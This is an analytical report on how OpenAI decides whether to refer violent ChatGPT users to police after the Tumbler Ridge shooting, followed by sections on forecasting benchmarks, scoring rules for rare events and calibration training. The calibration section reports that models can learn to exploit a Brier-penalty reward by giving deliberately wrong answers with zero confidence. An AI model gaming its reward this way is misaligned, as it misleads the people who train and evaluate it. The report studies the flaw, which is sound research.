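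In the letter, O'Leary dates the changes to the "past several months", which suggests that they began before the shooting. Global News asked exactly when they began but got no answer. If OpenAI had loosened its criteria by the winter, reviewing closed cases under the new criteria might have brought this one to the police in time.

The word "imminent" in the standard also causes difficulty, because the attack came eight months after the ban and so was probably not imminent in June. Even an employee who knew the date of the attack could have concluded that the case did not meet the standard. Any fault may therefore lie in the standard rather than in how the staff applied it.

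Banning the account did not end the attacker's use of ChatGPT. OpenAI discovered a second account only after the police released the attacker's name. *Our commitment to community safety* describes steps the company takes to stop banned users from returning. But a user who returns under another identity starts with a clean record, so the earlier warning no longer counts as evidence.

Ministers in Ottawa threatened to legislate if OpenAI did not change its procedures, The Logic reported. The company promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic reviews of the thresholds in its automated systems. Solomon also wanted it to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year, according to *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026). The minister later said OpenAI had agreed to review old cases, but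 BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* notes that the company did not specifically confirm this.

OpenAI has since disclosed that it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). The company gave no figure for any earlier quarter and did not disclose how many referrals led to arrests or charges. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 emergency government requests for user data in the first half of 2026, but does not include a count of the company's own referrals over violence.

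OpenAI linked to two news stories to show that referrals disrupt violent plots. One was about cyberstalking in Florida, and the other was about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI about the farmer, and the FBI told Brazil's justice ministry. He spent 54 days in custody before his release on 13 August, so the arrest came around 20 June and the referral was not one of the 200. He denies guilt. His lawyer argues that OpenAI gave investigators his messages without ChatGPT's replies, which could matter a good deal if the replies showed who introduced the idea of violence.

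### Screening a billion people

ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, and nobody knows how many are planning to kill someone. Suppose that out of a billion users, 100 will attempt a deadly attack within a year and reveal something about it to the chatbot. The base rate is then 1 in 10 million. The error rates in this table are also invented, but plausible for a good system.

| Step | Share passed on: attackers / harmless users | Attackers remaining | Harmless users remaining | Harmless users per attacker |
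|---|---|---|---|---|
| All users | – | 100 | 1 billion | 10 million |
| Automated flag | 90% / 0.1% | 90 | 1,000,000 | 11,111 |
| First human review | 80% / 1% | 72 | 10,000 | 139 |
| Investigation | 75% / 5% | 54 | 500 | 9 |

The company would refer about nine harmless people to the police for each real attacker. That number would rise to 139 if it skipped the investigation, and to more than 11,000 if it referred every automated flag. Each step that screens out harmless people also screens out some attackers, and in total the company would miss 46 of the 100.

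Flagging only 0.1% of harmless users a year is harder than it sounds, because someone who has 100 conversations gives the software 100 chances to make a mistake. It can wrongly flag only about one conversation in 100,000. The assumption that the first reviewers pass on only 1% of harmless cases may also be optimistic, because they read the same words as the software. A novelist's draft or a furious joke that misled the software is more likely than an ordinary chat to mislead a person. If the reviewers passed on 10% instead, the company would refer 93 harmless people per attacker. A base rate ten times lower would have the same effect.

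On the original assumptions, 25 attackers would reveal themselves in an average quarter. Even if OpenAI referred all of them, they would make up only one in eight of 200 referrals. The share of referrals that concern some real danger could be much higher, because the company also refers people over lesser threats. As with the security alerts in Illinois, the base rate depends on what counts as a real event.

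### A review, a visit or an armed response

Whether nine harmless people per attacker is too many depends on what happens to them, because each response has its own action threshold. For illustration, a needless welfare check (a visit by an officer or health worker to see whether someone is safe) could count as one unit of harm, and a deadly attack as 10,000.

| Response | Harm to a harmless person | Attacks prevented | Worthwhile if the probability is above |
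|---|---|---|---|
| An employee reads the flagged conversation | 0.01 | 6% | 1 in 60,000 |
| Welfare check | 1 | 10% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Armed police instead of a welfare check, attack weeks away | 50 | 12% | 1 in 5 |
| Armed police instead of a welfare check, attack expected today | 50 | 60% | 1 in 100 |

Reading conversations helps stop 6% of the flagged attackers, but only through the later steps, in which 54 of the 90 are referred and a check then stops a tenth of those. Reading is clearly worthwhile after an automated flag, when the probability that the person is an attacker is 1 in 11,000, but not for people the software has not flagged, for whom it is about 1 in 100 million.

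The last two rows compare armed police with a welfare check, because a check is the realistic alternative. If the attack is weeks away, armed police can do little more than an unarmed visitor. They add 49 units of harm and prevent another 2% of attacks, worth 200 units, so the threshold is 49 / 249, or about 20%. If the attack is expected the same day, armed police may be able to stop it, and the threshold falls to 1%.

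After the investigation, the probability that a referred user is an attacker is about 10%. That easily justifies a welfare check, but it justifies sending armed police only if an attack is imminent. Requiring imminence before telling anyone at all makes less sense, because a welfare check can be useful months before an attack.

On these numbers, OpenAI would be justified in seeking a welfare check after the first human review, when the probability of an attack is 1 in 140, even though that would mean 10,000 needless visits a year. But if a check prevents only 1% of attacks, the probability would have to be at least about 1 in 100 to justify one. The conclusion therefore depends on how often a visit prevents an attack, and there is very little evidence about that.

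The Tumbler Ridge case illustrates the uncertainty. Police had already visited the attacker's home several times over mental health problems. According to the RCMP, officers had once seized guns there and later returned them to their lawful owner. Another visit might have changed nothing, or the conversations might have convinced officers not to return the guns.

A company that refers a user to the police does not choose how they respond. If one referral in 20 led to an armed visit and the rest to ordinary checks, referring a harmless person would cause 3.45 units of harm on average. If referrals still prevented 10% of attacks, the threshold for referral would rise from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 290. A known contact in the police force may lower that harm, because the company can explain how sure it is and what it has not seen.

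### What threat assessment can predict

Psychologists and police officers who specialise in threat assessment try to judge whether a particular person is moving towards violence. One of the field's best-known studies, *The Final Report and Findings of the Safe School Initiative* (Vossekuil, Fein and colleagues, 2002), examined 37 school attacks for the US Secret Service and Department of Education and found no useful profile of an attacker. In about four-fifths of the attacks, at least one other person had known that the attacker was considering or planning it. Fewer than one in five attackers had threatened their targets directly.

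These findings support OpenAI's decision to stop requiring a stated target, since a rule that requires an explicit threat is likely to miss most attackers. They are less helpful for deciding whom to refer. The study included only attackers, so it provides an estimate of how common a warning sign is among them but not among everyone else, and a likelihood ratio requires both. Despair, anger and a fascination with guns may be common among attackers, but a great many harmless teenagers share them.

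Formal risk scores do not solve the base-rate problem. Fazel, Singh and colleagues (2012) pooled studies of these scores covering nearly 25,000 people and found that 41% of those rated at moderate or high risk of violence went on to commit a violent offence. Most of these people were prisoners, offenders or psychiatric patients, among whom violence is far more common than among chatbot users. The same scores would have a much lower positive predictive value in the general population.

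For this reason, threat assessors generally treat a warning as the start of an inquiry. They talk to the person and the family, find out whether there are weapons in the house, and look for preparations. A chatbot company can do almost none of this. It sees what a user types, while the police may know about the user's guns, a school may know about a grievance, and both may be unaware of the conversations. Combining this information could considerably raise a probability of 1 in 140, provided the sources are not merely repeating one another.

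### The case for reporting and the case against

The strongest reason to report is that eight deaths are thousands of times worse than an unnecessary visit, which justifies referring even people who are very probably harmless. British Columbia claims in its lawsuit that a single phone call to the RCMP could have prevented the shooting. Nobody can know that, but the call could be worth making even if it was unlikely to succeed. A company may also have its own reasons to stay silent, such as avoiding bad publicity, so it may be a poor judge of where to set the threshold. British Columbia Premier David Eby has called for a national reporting threshold, according to Fortune.

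Opponents of wider reporting point out that most people it would affect have done nothing wrong. OpenAI told the Globe and Mail that referring users too often could distress a young person if officers arrived unannounced. Edelson, a law firm that has sued OpenAI, quotes this statement in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*. Armed officers may frighten, injure or occasionally kill someone in a mental health crisis. An alternative, summed up in the title of Geist's (2026) column *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, is for companies to disclose more about how they handle violent conversations instead of referring more users to the police.

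In the example, employees read the conversations of a million harmless people each year, which invades their privacy even if the police never visit them. Some of these people will have described violent thoughts because the thoughts frightened them and they wanted help. If such users learn that a conversation may reach the police, they may stop confiding in the chatbot, and some may not tell anyone at all.

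The detector would also be less useful if attackers stopped revealing their plans. If half of them stopped but harmless people wrote as before, the company would refer 27 attackers and 500 harmless people a year, or about 19 harmless people for each attacker. Harmless people might become more guarded too, which would reduce false alarms. Nobody has measured either effect.

OpenAI is also adding responses that do not involve the police. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) describes plans for ChatGPT to end a conversation when a user fixates on seriously harming someone, and for OpenAI to pause the account if this happens several times. These measures do far less harm to a harmless user than a police visit does, so a much lower probability of violence justifies them. But a user in distress may feel rejected, and a determined attacker can open another account,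 as the Tumbler Ridge attacker did.

### What a single miss can show

People know about this decision because it ended in a massacre, but they do not hear about banned users who never hurt anyone. Any threshold above zero will miss some attackers, and the illustrative system missed 46 in 100 despite good error rates. We should therefore expect misses from a well-chosen threshold as well as from a bad one.

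The number of similar cases OpenAI closed is missing. If the attacker was one of 500 banned users who had written comparable things, the observed rate is 1 in 500, twice the illustrative threshold for a welfare check, and the company should probably have referred them all. If there were 50,000 such users, a visit to each would have been hard to justify. Even with that number, a single attack would give only a rough estimate of the rate. At 95% confidence, one attack in 500 cases is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90.

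The case may also have exposed an error unrelated to the threshold. The full conversations and the staff's written assessments from June 2025 would help show whether reviewers overlooked clear signs of planning or saw the danger but followed a rule that required imminence. Some of the conversations have become public through an American journalist (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*), but they cannot show what the reviewers thought.

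To judge the threshold itself, OpenAI would have to publish how many cases it flags and how many end in closure, a ban or a referral, and someone would have to find out what happened to the people involved. An independent body could check a random sample of closed cases against criminal records and publish only the totals, though this would intrude on harmless users' privacy. As with closed security alerts, if a sample of 3,000 contained no attacks, the rate would probably be below 1 in 1,000, just low enough to justify leaving such cases closed under the illustrative threshold.

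Referred cases are harder to interpret. If police visit someone who then does nothing, the person may have been harmless or the visit may have worked. Counting arrests does not settle this, because an arrest does not prove that someone planned an attack. Comparing people just above the referral threshold with people just below it would be more informative, since the two groups should be about equally dangerous. If far fewer of the people OpenAI referred went on to commit violence, the visits probably helped.

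The company's first safety report is due in early 2027 and will cover the second half of 2026, but OpenAI has not specified which figures it will include. The reassessment that Solomon requested would show sooner how many of the past year's closed cases the looser criteria would send to the police. That number would measure how many extra people OpenAI must refer under a standard loose enough to catch the Tumbler Ridge attacker.

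## Forecasting tests and very unlikely events

A company may estimate that a worrying user has a 1 in 1,000 chance of attacking someone, but it can hardly check the figure because it seldom learns what such users go on to do. Forecasts of public events, such as election results or price rises, are easier to check. Researchers ask a language model for the probability of an event, wait for the outcome and score the answer. By July 2026, the best systems did about as well as the best human forecasters on one leading test. But catastrophes are far rarer than most events in these tests, and errors about very rare events barely change the usual score.

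### What a mistake about a rare event costs

Most benchmarks use the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probability *p* and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. If the true chance is *q*, the average score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = q(1-q) + (p-q)^2.$$

A forecaster who states the true chance *q* still has an expected score of *q*(1 − *q*), and stating *p* instead adds (*p* − *q*)². Stating 40% for an event with a 50% chance adds 0.1², or 0.01 points. Stating 1% for an event with a chance of 1 in 10,000 adds 0.0099², or about 0.0001 points, which is about a hundredth as much even though the stated probability is a hundred times too high.

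The *logarithmic score* is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. If an event happens, having said 1% costs 4.6 points, having said one in a million costs 13.8, and having said zero costs infinitely many. The average cost of a mistake is

$$q \ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

| True chance | Stated probability | Brier cost | Logarithmic cost |
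|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 0.01 | 0.020 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 0.0001 | 0.0095 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.00000001 | 0.0004 |

The logarithmic score is much better at detecting the inflated 1%, which it penalizes nearly half as heavily as the error about the even-odds event. Neither score is good at detecting an estimate that is too low, because the event that would expose it almost never happens.

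In triage, the Brier score often penalizes harmless errors more than harmful ones. If a missed event is 10,000 times as bad as a needless check, a model that estimates a 40% chance when the true chance is 50% will still recommend the check. Its error does no harm, but makes its average Brier score worse by 0.01. A model that estimates a chance of one in a million when the true chance is 1 in 1,000 will skip a check well worth making, and its average score will be worse by only 0.000001.

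### Too few questions and some wrong answers

Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, show how this affects a ranking. Their example is a test with 50 questions about events with a 50% chance and 50 about events with a 5% chance, where lower scores are better. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the even-odds questions, and scores 0.125 overall. Another knows only the base rate of the rare events but scores 0.15 instead of 0.25 on the even-odds questions. Its overall score is about 0.1, so it ranks higher. If the rare events had a chance of 1 in 10,000, predicting them perfectly would improve the overall score by only 0.00005.

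A test of ordinary size would probably contain no such event. With 500 questions about events that each have a 1 in 10,000 chance, there is a 95% chance that none happens. If none does, a forecaster who said zero every time would beat one who gave the correct probability, under either score. Anyone who wants to top a leaderboard may therefore be tempted to say zero. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a human contest who had chosen answers to maximise the chance of winning rather than the accuracy of each answer.

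By the rule of three, a claim that the chance is no higher than 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000 comparable cases without an event. Showing that the chance is not far lower requires some events to occur. At that rate, a million cases would produce about 100 events, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 20%.

The recorded outcomes would also have to be extremely accurate. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1–5% for an automated method of looking up outcomes. If 1% of 30,000 harmless cases were wrongly recorded as events, there would be 300 false events and about three real ones, and a model that forecast 1% would outscore one that correctly forecast 1 in 10,000. Tests built from news articles also contain too many surprising events, because newspapers seldom report that something unlikely didn't happen.

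Calibration, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, has a different weakness, which is that it can favour a less informed forecast. Paleka and colleagues describe a conclave of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. Giving each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated but provides no information about who will win. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual pope, and about 0.5% to each of the others. Since one of the five favourites wins, events given a 10% chance happen 20% of the time, and the calibration looks worse. The informed forecast correctly gets the better Brier score, 0.0085 compared with 0.0099 (lower is better).

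### What the benchmarks have found

A fair comparison needs a plain base-rate forecast, which gives every question the same probability. In September 2026, Li, Li and Cong made this comparison in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, using 3,000 resolved questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. They gave six models only the wording of each question, with no news or search. About 1,500 of the questions resolved after June 2025, a cutoff chosen so that the models would be unlikely to know the answers.

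| Model | Brier score | Base-rate forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.183 | 0.216 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.186 | 0.216 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.189 | 0.217 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.192 | 0.216 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.210 | 0.216 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.234 | 0.216 |

The Claude models beat the base rate by 11–15%, the larger Qwen model roughly matched it, and the smaller one did worse. All six models are now old and would probably have done better with access to news.

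A base-rate forecast scores 0.216 only if the less common answer is correct about 32% of the time, so most of these questions cannot have concerned very rare events. On a set of only 1-in-10,000 events, the base-rate forecast would score about 0.0001 and a model that always said 1% would score about 0.0002. Both scores look excellent, but the model's would be twice as bad as the baseline's. Comparing a model with the base-rate forecast could therefore reveal errors about rare events if researchers separated the questions by rarity, but Li and colleagues separated them by subject and date.

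The best-known comparison with people is ForecastBench, which tests models on questions taken from prediction markets and questions generated from databases. It compares them with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

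The superforecasters had last made predictions in 2024, on different questions, so the institute had to adjust for difficulty. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) objects that this is partly an extrapolation, and that developers now know which kinds of database questions to expect. Good Judgment owns the Superforecaster trademark, so it has an interest in the result, but the institute also acknowledges the extrapolation and planned a new human round for autumn 2026. The professionals still beat the bots in a tournament that the forecasting site Metaculus ran in early 2026, with 173 bots and 297 scored questions.

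Matching superforecasters on ForecastBench is almost no evidence that a model can forecast catastrophes well. An earlier post, the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, reported that models trailed superforecasters by 0.017 Brier points, a gap it equated with about a year of progress. A model that assigns a probability of 1% instead of 1 in 10,000 loses 0.0001 points, equal to about two days of progress at that rate.

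### Calibration below 10%

Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, gave 12 models 464 questions from Metaculus, along with summaries of recent news. The models tended to be overconfident about events they thought likely, but seemed fairly well calibrated for events they gave less than a 10% chance. This is encouraging, but the test had too few questions to show much about the lower end of that range. Even if 100 of the forecasts were below 10% and none of those events happened, the true rate could still be 3%.

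Lu also concludes that experts did far better than the models, with a score of 0.0225 against 0.1352 for OpenAI's o3. These scores are not comparable, because the experts' score is the median across questions and o3's is an average. The experts' average was 0.1573, on 157 of the questions, so there is no sign of a large gap. A median is an especially bad summary for rare events, because a forecaster who always says zero will have a perfect median even after missing every catastrophe.

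*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 models on Prophet Arena, a larger benchmark based on the betting site Kalshi. It covered 1,367 events, about three-quarters of them in sport, and the models saw news and current market prices. GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.184, about the same as the market's 0.187. Its stated probabilities differed from observed frequencies by 4.2 percentage points on average, compared with 6.9 for the market. The best-calibrated model, o3, was almost always right when it gave a probability below 10% or above 90%.

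The 1,367 events contained 72,136 yes-or-no propositions, which is more than 30,000. But propositions about the same event, such as which team will win a championship, are far from independent. Yang and colleagues' calibration charts also group all forecasts from 0 to 10% together, which can hide very large errors. Suppose half of the forecasts in the group say 1% for events with a chance of 1 in 10,000, and the other half say 4% for events with a chance of 5%. The average forecast and the average frequency are both about 2.5%, so the group looks almost perfectly calibrated even though half of its forecasts are a hundred times too high.

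None of these benchmarks tests models on events as rare as catastrophes, but there is some reason to test how carefully models distinguish between low probabilities. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum, which studies early warning of mass atrocities, reports on research led by the psychologist Barbara Mellers, which found that vague phrases and coarse scales made forecasts less accurate. One of Mellers's co-authors said that precise numbers helped most with very rare events.

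### Overstating whatever the question names

A model might also lean consistently towards good or bad outcomes. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, gave 16 models 60 short scenarios, such as someone taking an exam, and asked separately for the probability of success and of failure. The two answers should add up to 100%. Cho and Koshiyama measured the discrepancy as

$$\text{skew} = s_{\text{success}} - (100 - s_{\text{failure}}),$$

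and called a positive skew optimistic. By this measure 14 models were optimistic, by 4 to 17 points, and two were pessimistic: Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7).

The label is doubtful because the formula simplifies to *s*(success) + *s*(failure) − 100, which stays the same if success and failure are swapped. A model that gives success 40% and failure 75% has a skew of +15, but few people would call it optimistic. A positive skew means that the model overstates whichever outcome the question names. For example, GPT-5.4-mini gave average probabilities above 50% to both success and failure.

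That finding matters more for triage than optimism would. An analyst who asks "How likely is it that this is an attack?" may get a higher figure than one who asks how likely the alert is to be harmless and subtracts the answer from 100%. Asking both questions is an easy way to check for this. When the scenario stated the base rate, the models repeated it and the skew disappeared. Warning GPT-5.4 about optimism lowered its average answer by 3.6 points, only about a third of its skew.

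Cho and Koshiyama chose scenarios with reasonable answers between 20% and 80%, so their results don't show how models handle rare events. If a model overstated the probability of a 1-in-10,000 event by one percentage point, its answer would be about 100 times too high.

### Better models with worse extremes

In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) come closest to testing forecasts of extreme outcomes. Instead of yes-or-no answers, they asked for a range of values, such as the number of measles cases that the outcome had only a 10% chance of exceeding. They scored the whole range by adding up Brier scores over every possible threshold, so a forecast of a billion cases when 1,000 occur scores far worse than a forecast of 10,000. On a single question about whether cases will exceed 5,000, both forecasts would simply be wrong.

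In a simulated strategy game, more capable models made better short-term forecasts but worse long-term ones. Across 28 models, the correlation between general ability and accuracy was +0.67 for short-term forecasts and −0.42 for long-term ones. On yes-or-no questions about the same game, scored in the usual way, more capable models did better (+0.45).

Merrill and colleagues traced the problem to quantities whose growth accelerates and may then suddenly stop, as in epidemics. The correlation was −0.62 in simulated epidemics, but +0.61 when growth was steady before the fall. They found the same reversal in data on Covid-19, house prices, hyperinflation and American measles outbreaks from 1928 to 1962. The better models detected the growth but extended it too far, so their upper estimates became much too high, while their lower estimates hardly changed.

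The models relied on the recent trend even though most epidemics peak and most bubbles burst, which resembles base-rate neglect. Telling them what they were forecasting improved their forecasts for Covid-19 but not for hyperinflation. In a forecast of 1980s Brazilian prices, Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform could end the inflation, then gave a central estimate about seven million times too high.

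In the measles data, the better models' upper estimates were closer to the peaks of severe outbreaks but much too high for routine seasons, which were more common. A hospital that fears running out of beds might accept the overestimates, so a high upper estimate is not always a fault. But the upper estimates concern one-in-ten outcomes, which are a thousand times more common than a 1-in-10,000 event.

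### When the reasoning may be wrong

If no test can confirm a tiny probability, its credibility depends on the reasoning behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argued that a calculated risk is really the probability of a catastrophe *given that the calculation is sound*. With *X* for the catastrophe and *A* for a sound argument,

$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A).$$

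Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report is seriously flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the possibility of error adds a risk of one in a million. The total risk is then about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the report is wrong.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a chance below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a disastrous black hole. Even with a figure that small in the report, the overall risk would still be one in a million under the same two assumptions about error.

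The true flaw rate is probably higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if they all received as much scrutiny as papers in leading journals, and many flawed papers never need retracting. They also describe a safety analysis for an earlier American accelerator, which put one risk below two in a billion a year. The argument had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw. After the accelerator had run for five years, two other researchers noticed that the analysis had treated the Earth's survival as stronger evidence of safety than it was, because nobody would have been left to observe the Earth's destruction. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower, but it depended on further assumptions.

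One objection is that an error could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower. That is correct for a moderate estimate, but an estimate of one in a billion can rise far more than it can fall. Another objection is that the argument could itself be wrong. Ord and colleagues accept this, but reply that even if their argument is 90% likely to be wrong, the 10% chance that it is right still raises an estimate of one in a billion to about one in ten million.

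Now suppose a language model reads an alarm and answers that the chance of a real attack is one in a million. In the report's first example, about 1 in 1,000 alarms was real. If the model's reasoning is seriously flawed in 1% of cases, and flawed cases are real as often as other alarms, the chance is

$$0.99 \times 0.000001 + 0.01 \times 0.001 \approx 0.000011,$$

or about 1 in 91,000. This is eleven times the model's figure, but still too low to justify a check if the threshold is 1 in 10,001. If the reasoning is flawed in 10% of cases, the chance is about 1 in 9,900, and a check is just worthwhile. It would also be worthwhile if the model had said one in a billion. An organisation should therefore put its effort into measuring how often the reasoning fails, since the number of zeros in the answer hardly matters. A model's rate of invention limits how far its alarms can raise a probability,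 and its rate of flawed reasoning limits how far its dismissals can lower one.

The result depends heavily on the assumed chance of an attack when the reasoning fails. Assuming 50% gives every alarm, however absurd, at least a 0.5% chance of being an attack, which is base-rate neglect again. The sensible starting point is the base rate among similar alarms, but this may be too low because an unfamiliar attack is the kind of case the model could get wrong, as the small security models that Canale trained did.

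The argument is much weaker when the tiny probability comes from counting. Ord and colleagues mention that lottery operators successfully work with probabilities below one in a million. If a model gives a probability of one in a million because that is the well-measured rate for such cases, and we then find a flaw in its reasoning, we would fall back on roughly the same figure.

A second, independent argument also helps. If another model's reasoning failed in 1% of cases, independently of the first, both would fail in only 1 in 10,000 cases, and the chance of an attack would fall to about 1.1 in a million. If half of the cases that misled the first model also misled the second, the chance of an attack would be about 6 in a million.

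A single event can be enough to discredit an estimate of one in a million. If a model assigns that probability to each of 10,000 alarms and its estimates are right, the chance that any of the alarms is real is only 1%, so even one real alarm is strong evidence against the estimates. Every very low probability that a model produces is therefore worth recording, even though the record will never be long enough to prove the estimates right.

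### Scores designed for rare probabilities

Researchers have begun to design scores for very small probabilities. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, July 2026) studies how often a language model produces a particular rare output, not how often something happens in the world. The outputs in its experiments had probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. This matters to developers because a model that answers billions of questions will sometimes give even very rare harmful replies.

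Their score for an estimate *p* of a true probability *q* is

$$B(q \mid p) = \int_q^p \frac{t-q}{(t+\varepsilon)^{\alpha}}\,dt.$$

The small number *ε* keeps the penalty finite when an estimate is zero, and *α* sets how heavily underestimates count compared with overestimates. Parulekar and Liu then rescale the result so that a 100-fold error gets about the same penalty for a one-in-a-billion event as for a one-in-a-million event. The table below shows the rescaled penalty for such an error, with *ε* small enough to ignore.

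| *α* | Estimate 100 times too high | Estimate 100 times too low |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (equivalent to the Brier score) | 4,900 | 0.5 |
| 1 (close to the logarithmic score) | 94 | 3.6 |
| 1.5 | 16 | 16 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 94 |

The Brier score penalizes a hundredfold overestimate of a rare risk 10,000 times as heavily as a hundredfold underestimate. Someone who worries more about missed catastrophes than false alarms would want an *α* above 1.5. This would not encourage exaggeration, because the true probability gets the best score at any *α*. The choice of *α* matters when every available estimate is imperfect.

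In Parulekar and Liu's experiments on small models with one, two or four layers, the ranking of estimation methods depended on how heavily underestimates counted relative to overestimates. When both counted about equally, their new method, which had less bias, beat the best existing method on two of the three models and nearly tied with it on the third. When underestimates counted much more, the older method could score better because it tended to overestimate.

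This score is hard to apply to world events. Parulekar and Liu could compare each estimate with a known true probability, but nobody knows the true probability of a missile attack. Forecasters see only whether an attack happens, and as long as none does, whoever gave the lowest probability will do best on any reasonable score.

The new estimation method suggests a partial way around this. It splits a rare event into a series of more common steps and multiplies their probabilities, so six steps with a 1 in 10 chance each give a probability of one in a million. Ord and colleagues also recommend checking whether a risk estimate correctly predicts smaller, more common accidents. A model that estimates the chance of a missile attack could also predict how many alarms will lead officers to consider a possible threat, and how many will lead to a threat assessment conference. Over 18 months in 1979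 and 1980, the first happened 147 times and the second four times. Those forecasts could be scored within a few years. The step from a threat assessment to a real attack would remain untested, and an error in its probability would change the final probability by the same factor.

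## Training models to give calibrated probabilities

Developers can train a model with the scores used to grade forecasts, rewarding it when its stated probabilities match what happens. They can instead train it to imitate a program that applies Bayes' rule, or leave the model unchanged and adjust its probabilities afterwards. All these methods improve calibration on average, but the published tests contain hardly any events as rare as the alarms that matter most in triage.

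### How calibrated current models are

Training can make a model overconfident. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was well calibrated until it was trained on human feedback, and less so afterwards. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) found a similar effect in six recent open-weight models. It also identified another cause of overconfidence: the models were up to 26% more confident in an answer of their own than in the same answer presented as the user's. Simply presenting the answer as the user's before asking for a confidence figure improved calibration by up to 26%.

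*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. To vary difficulty precisely, the researchers gave the models a person's sex and minimum age, then asked them to guess the age at death and estimate the probability that the guess was within a set number of years. The true probability came from American life tables. For a margin of one year, the models estimated 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. For a margin of 20 years, they estimated 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%.

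The models that reasoned before answering did much better. They gave an average probability of 53.5% when the true figure was 54.2%, while the others gave 66.5% when it was 52.8%. The models without reasoning gave a multiple of 5% in 91% of their answers. A model that answers only in multiples of 5% has to express a risk of 1 in 10,000 as either zero or 5%, which is 500 times too high.

Newer models are more accurate but not necessarily better calibrated. In *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a test of 15 leading models, the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several had worse Brier scores than a baseline that guessed at random and stated chance-level confidence. Buyers cannot easily check a model's calibration because developers seldom publish the figures. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) found no calibration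 figures in the model reports it surveyed.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually gives a model one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one. A lucky guess then earns as much as knowledge, and a model loses nothing by sounding certain. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state its confidence *q* as well, and subtracted a Brier penalty:

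$$\text{reward} = \begin{cases} 1-(1-q)^2 & \text{if the answer is right} \\ -q^2 & \text{if it is wrong.} \end{cases}$$

If the answer has probability *p* of being right, the average reward is highest when the model reports a probability *q* equal to *p*, and that maximum is *p*². So the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting that answer's true probability.

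The point for a correct answer is essential. With the Brier penalty alone, a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence loses nothing, while an honest answer with a 70% chance of being right loses 0.21 points on average. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* that models trained on ordinary datasets can learn to exploit this. Adding a point for correctness to a logarithmic penalty does not fully prevent it, because a deliberately wrong answer still scores better on average than an honest attempt with less than about a 65% chance of success.

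Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They first removed some of those paragraphs, so many of the answers were uncertain. The table shows the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy after grouping answers by confidence.

| Training | Correct on HotpotQA | Calibration error on HotpotQA | Calibration error on six unfamiliar tests |
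|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| The same, with a second model rating the answers | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Reward with the Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

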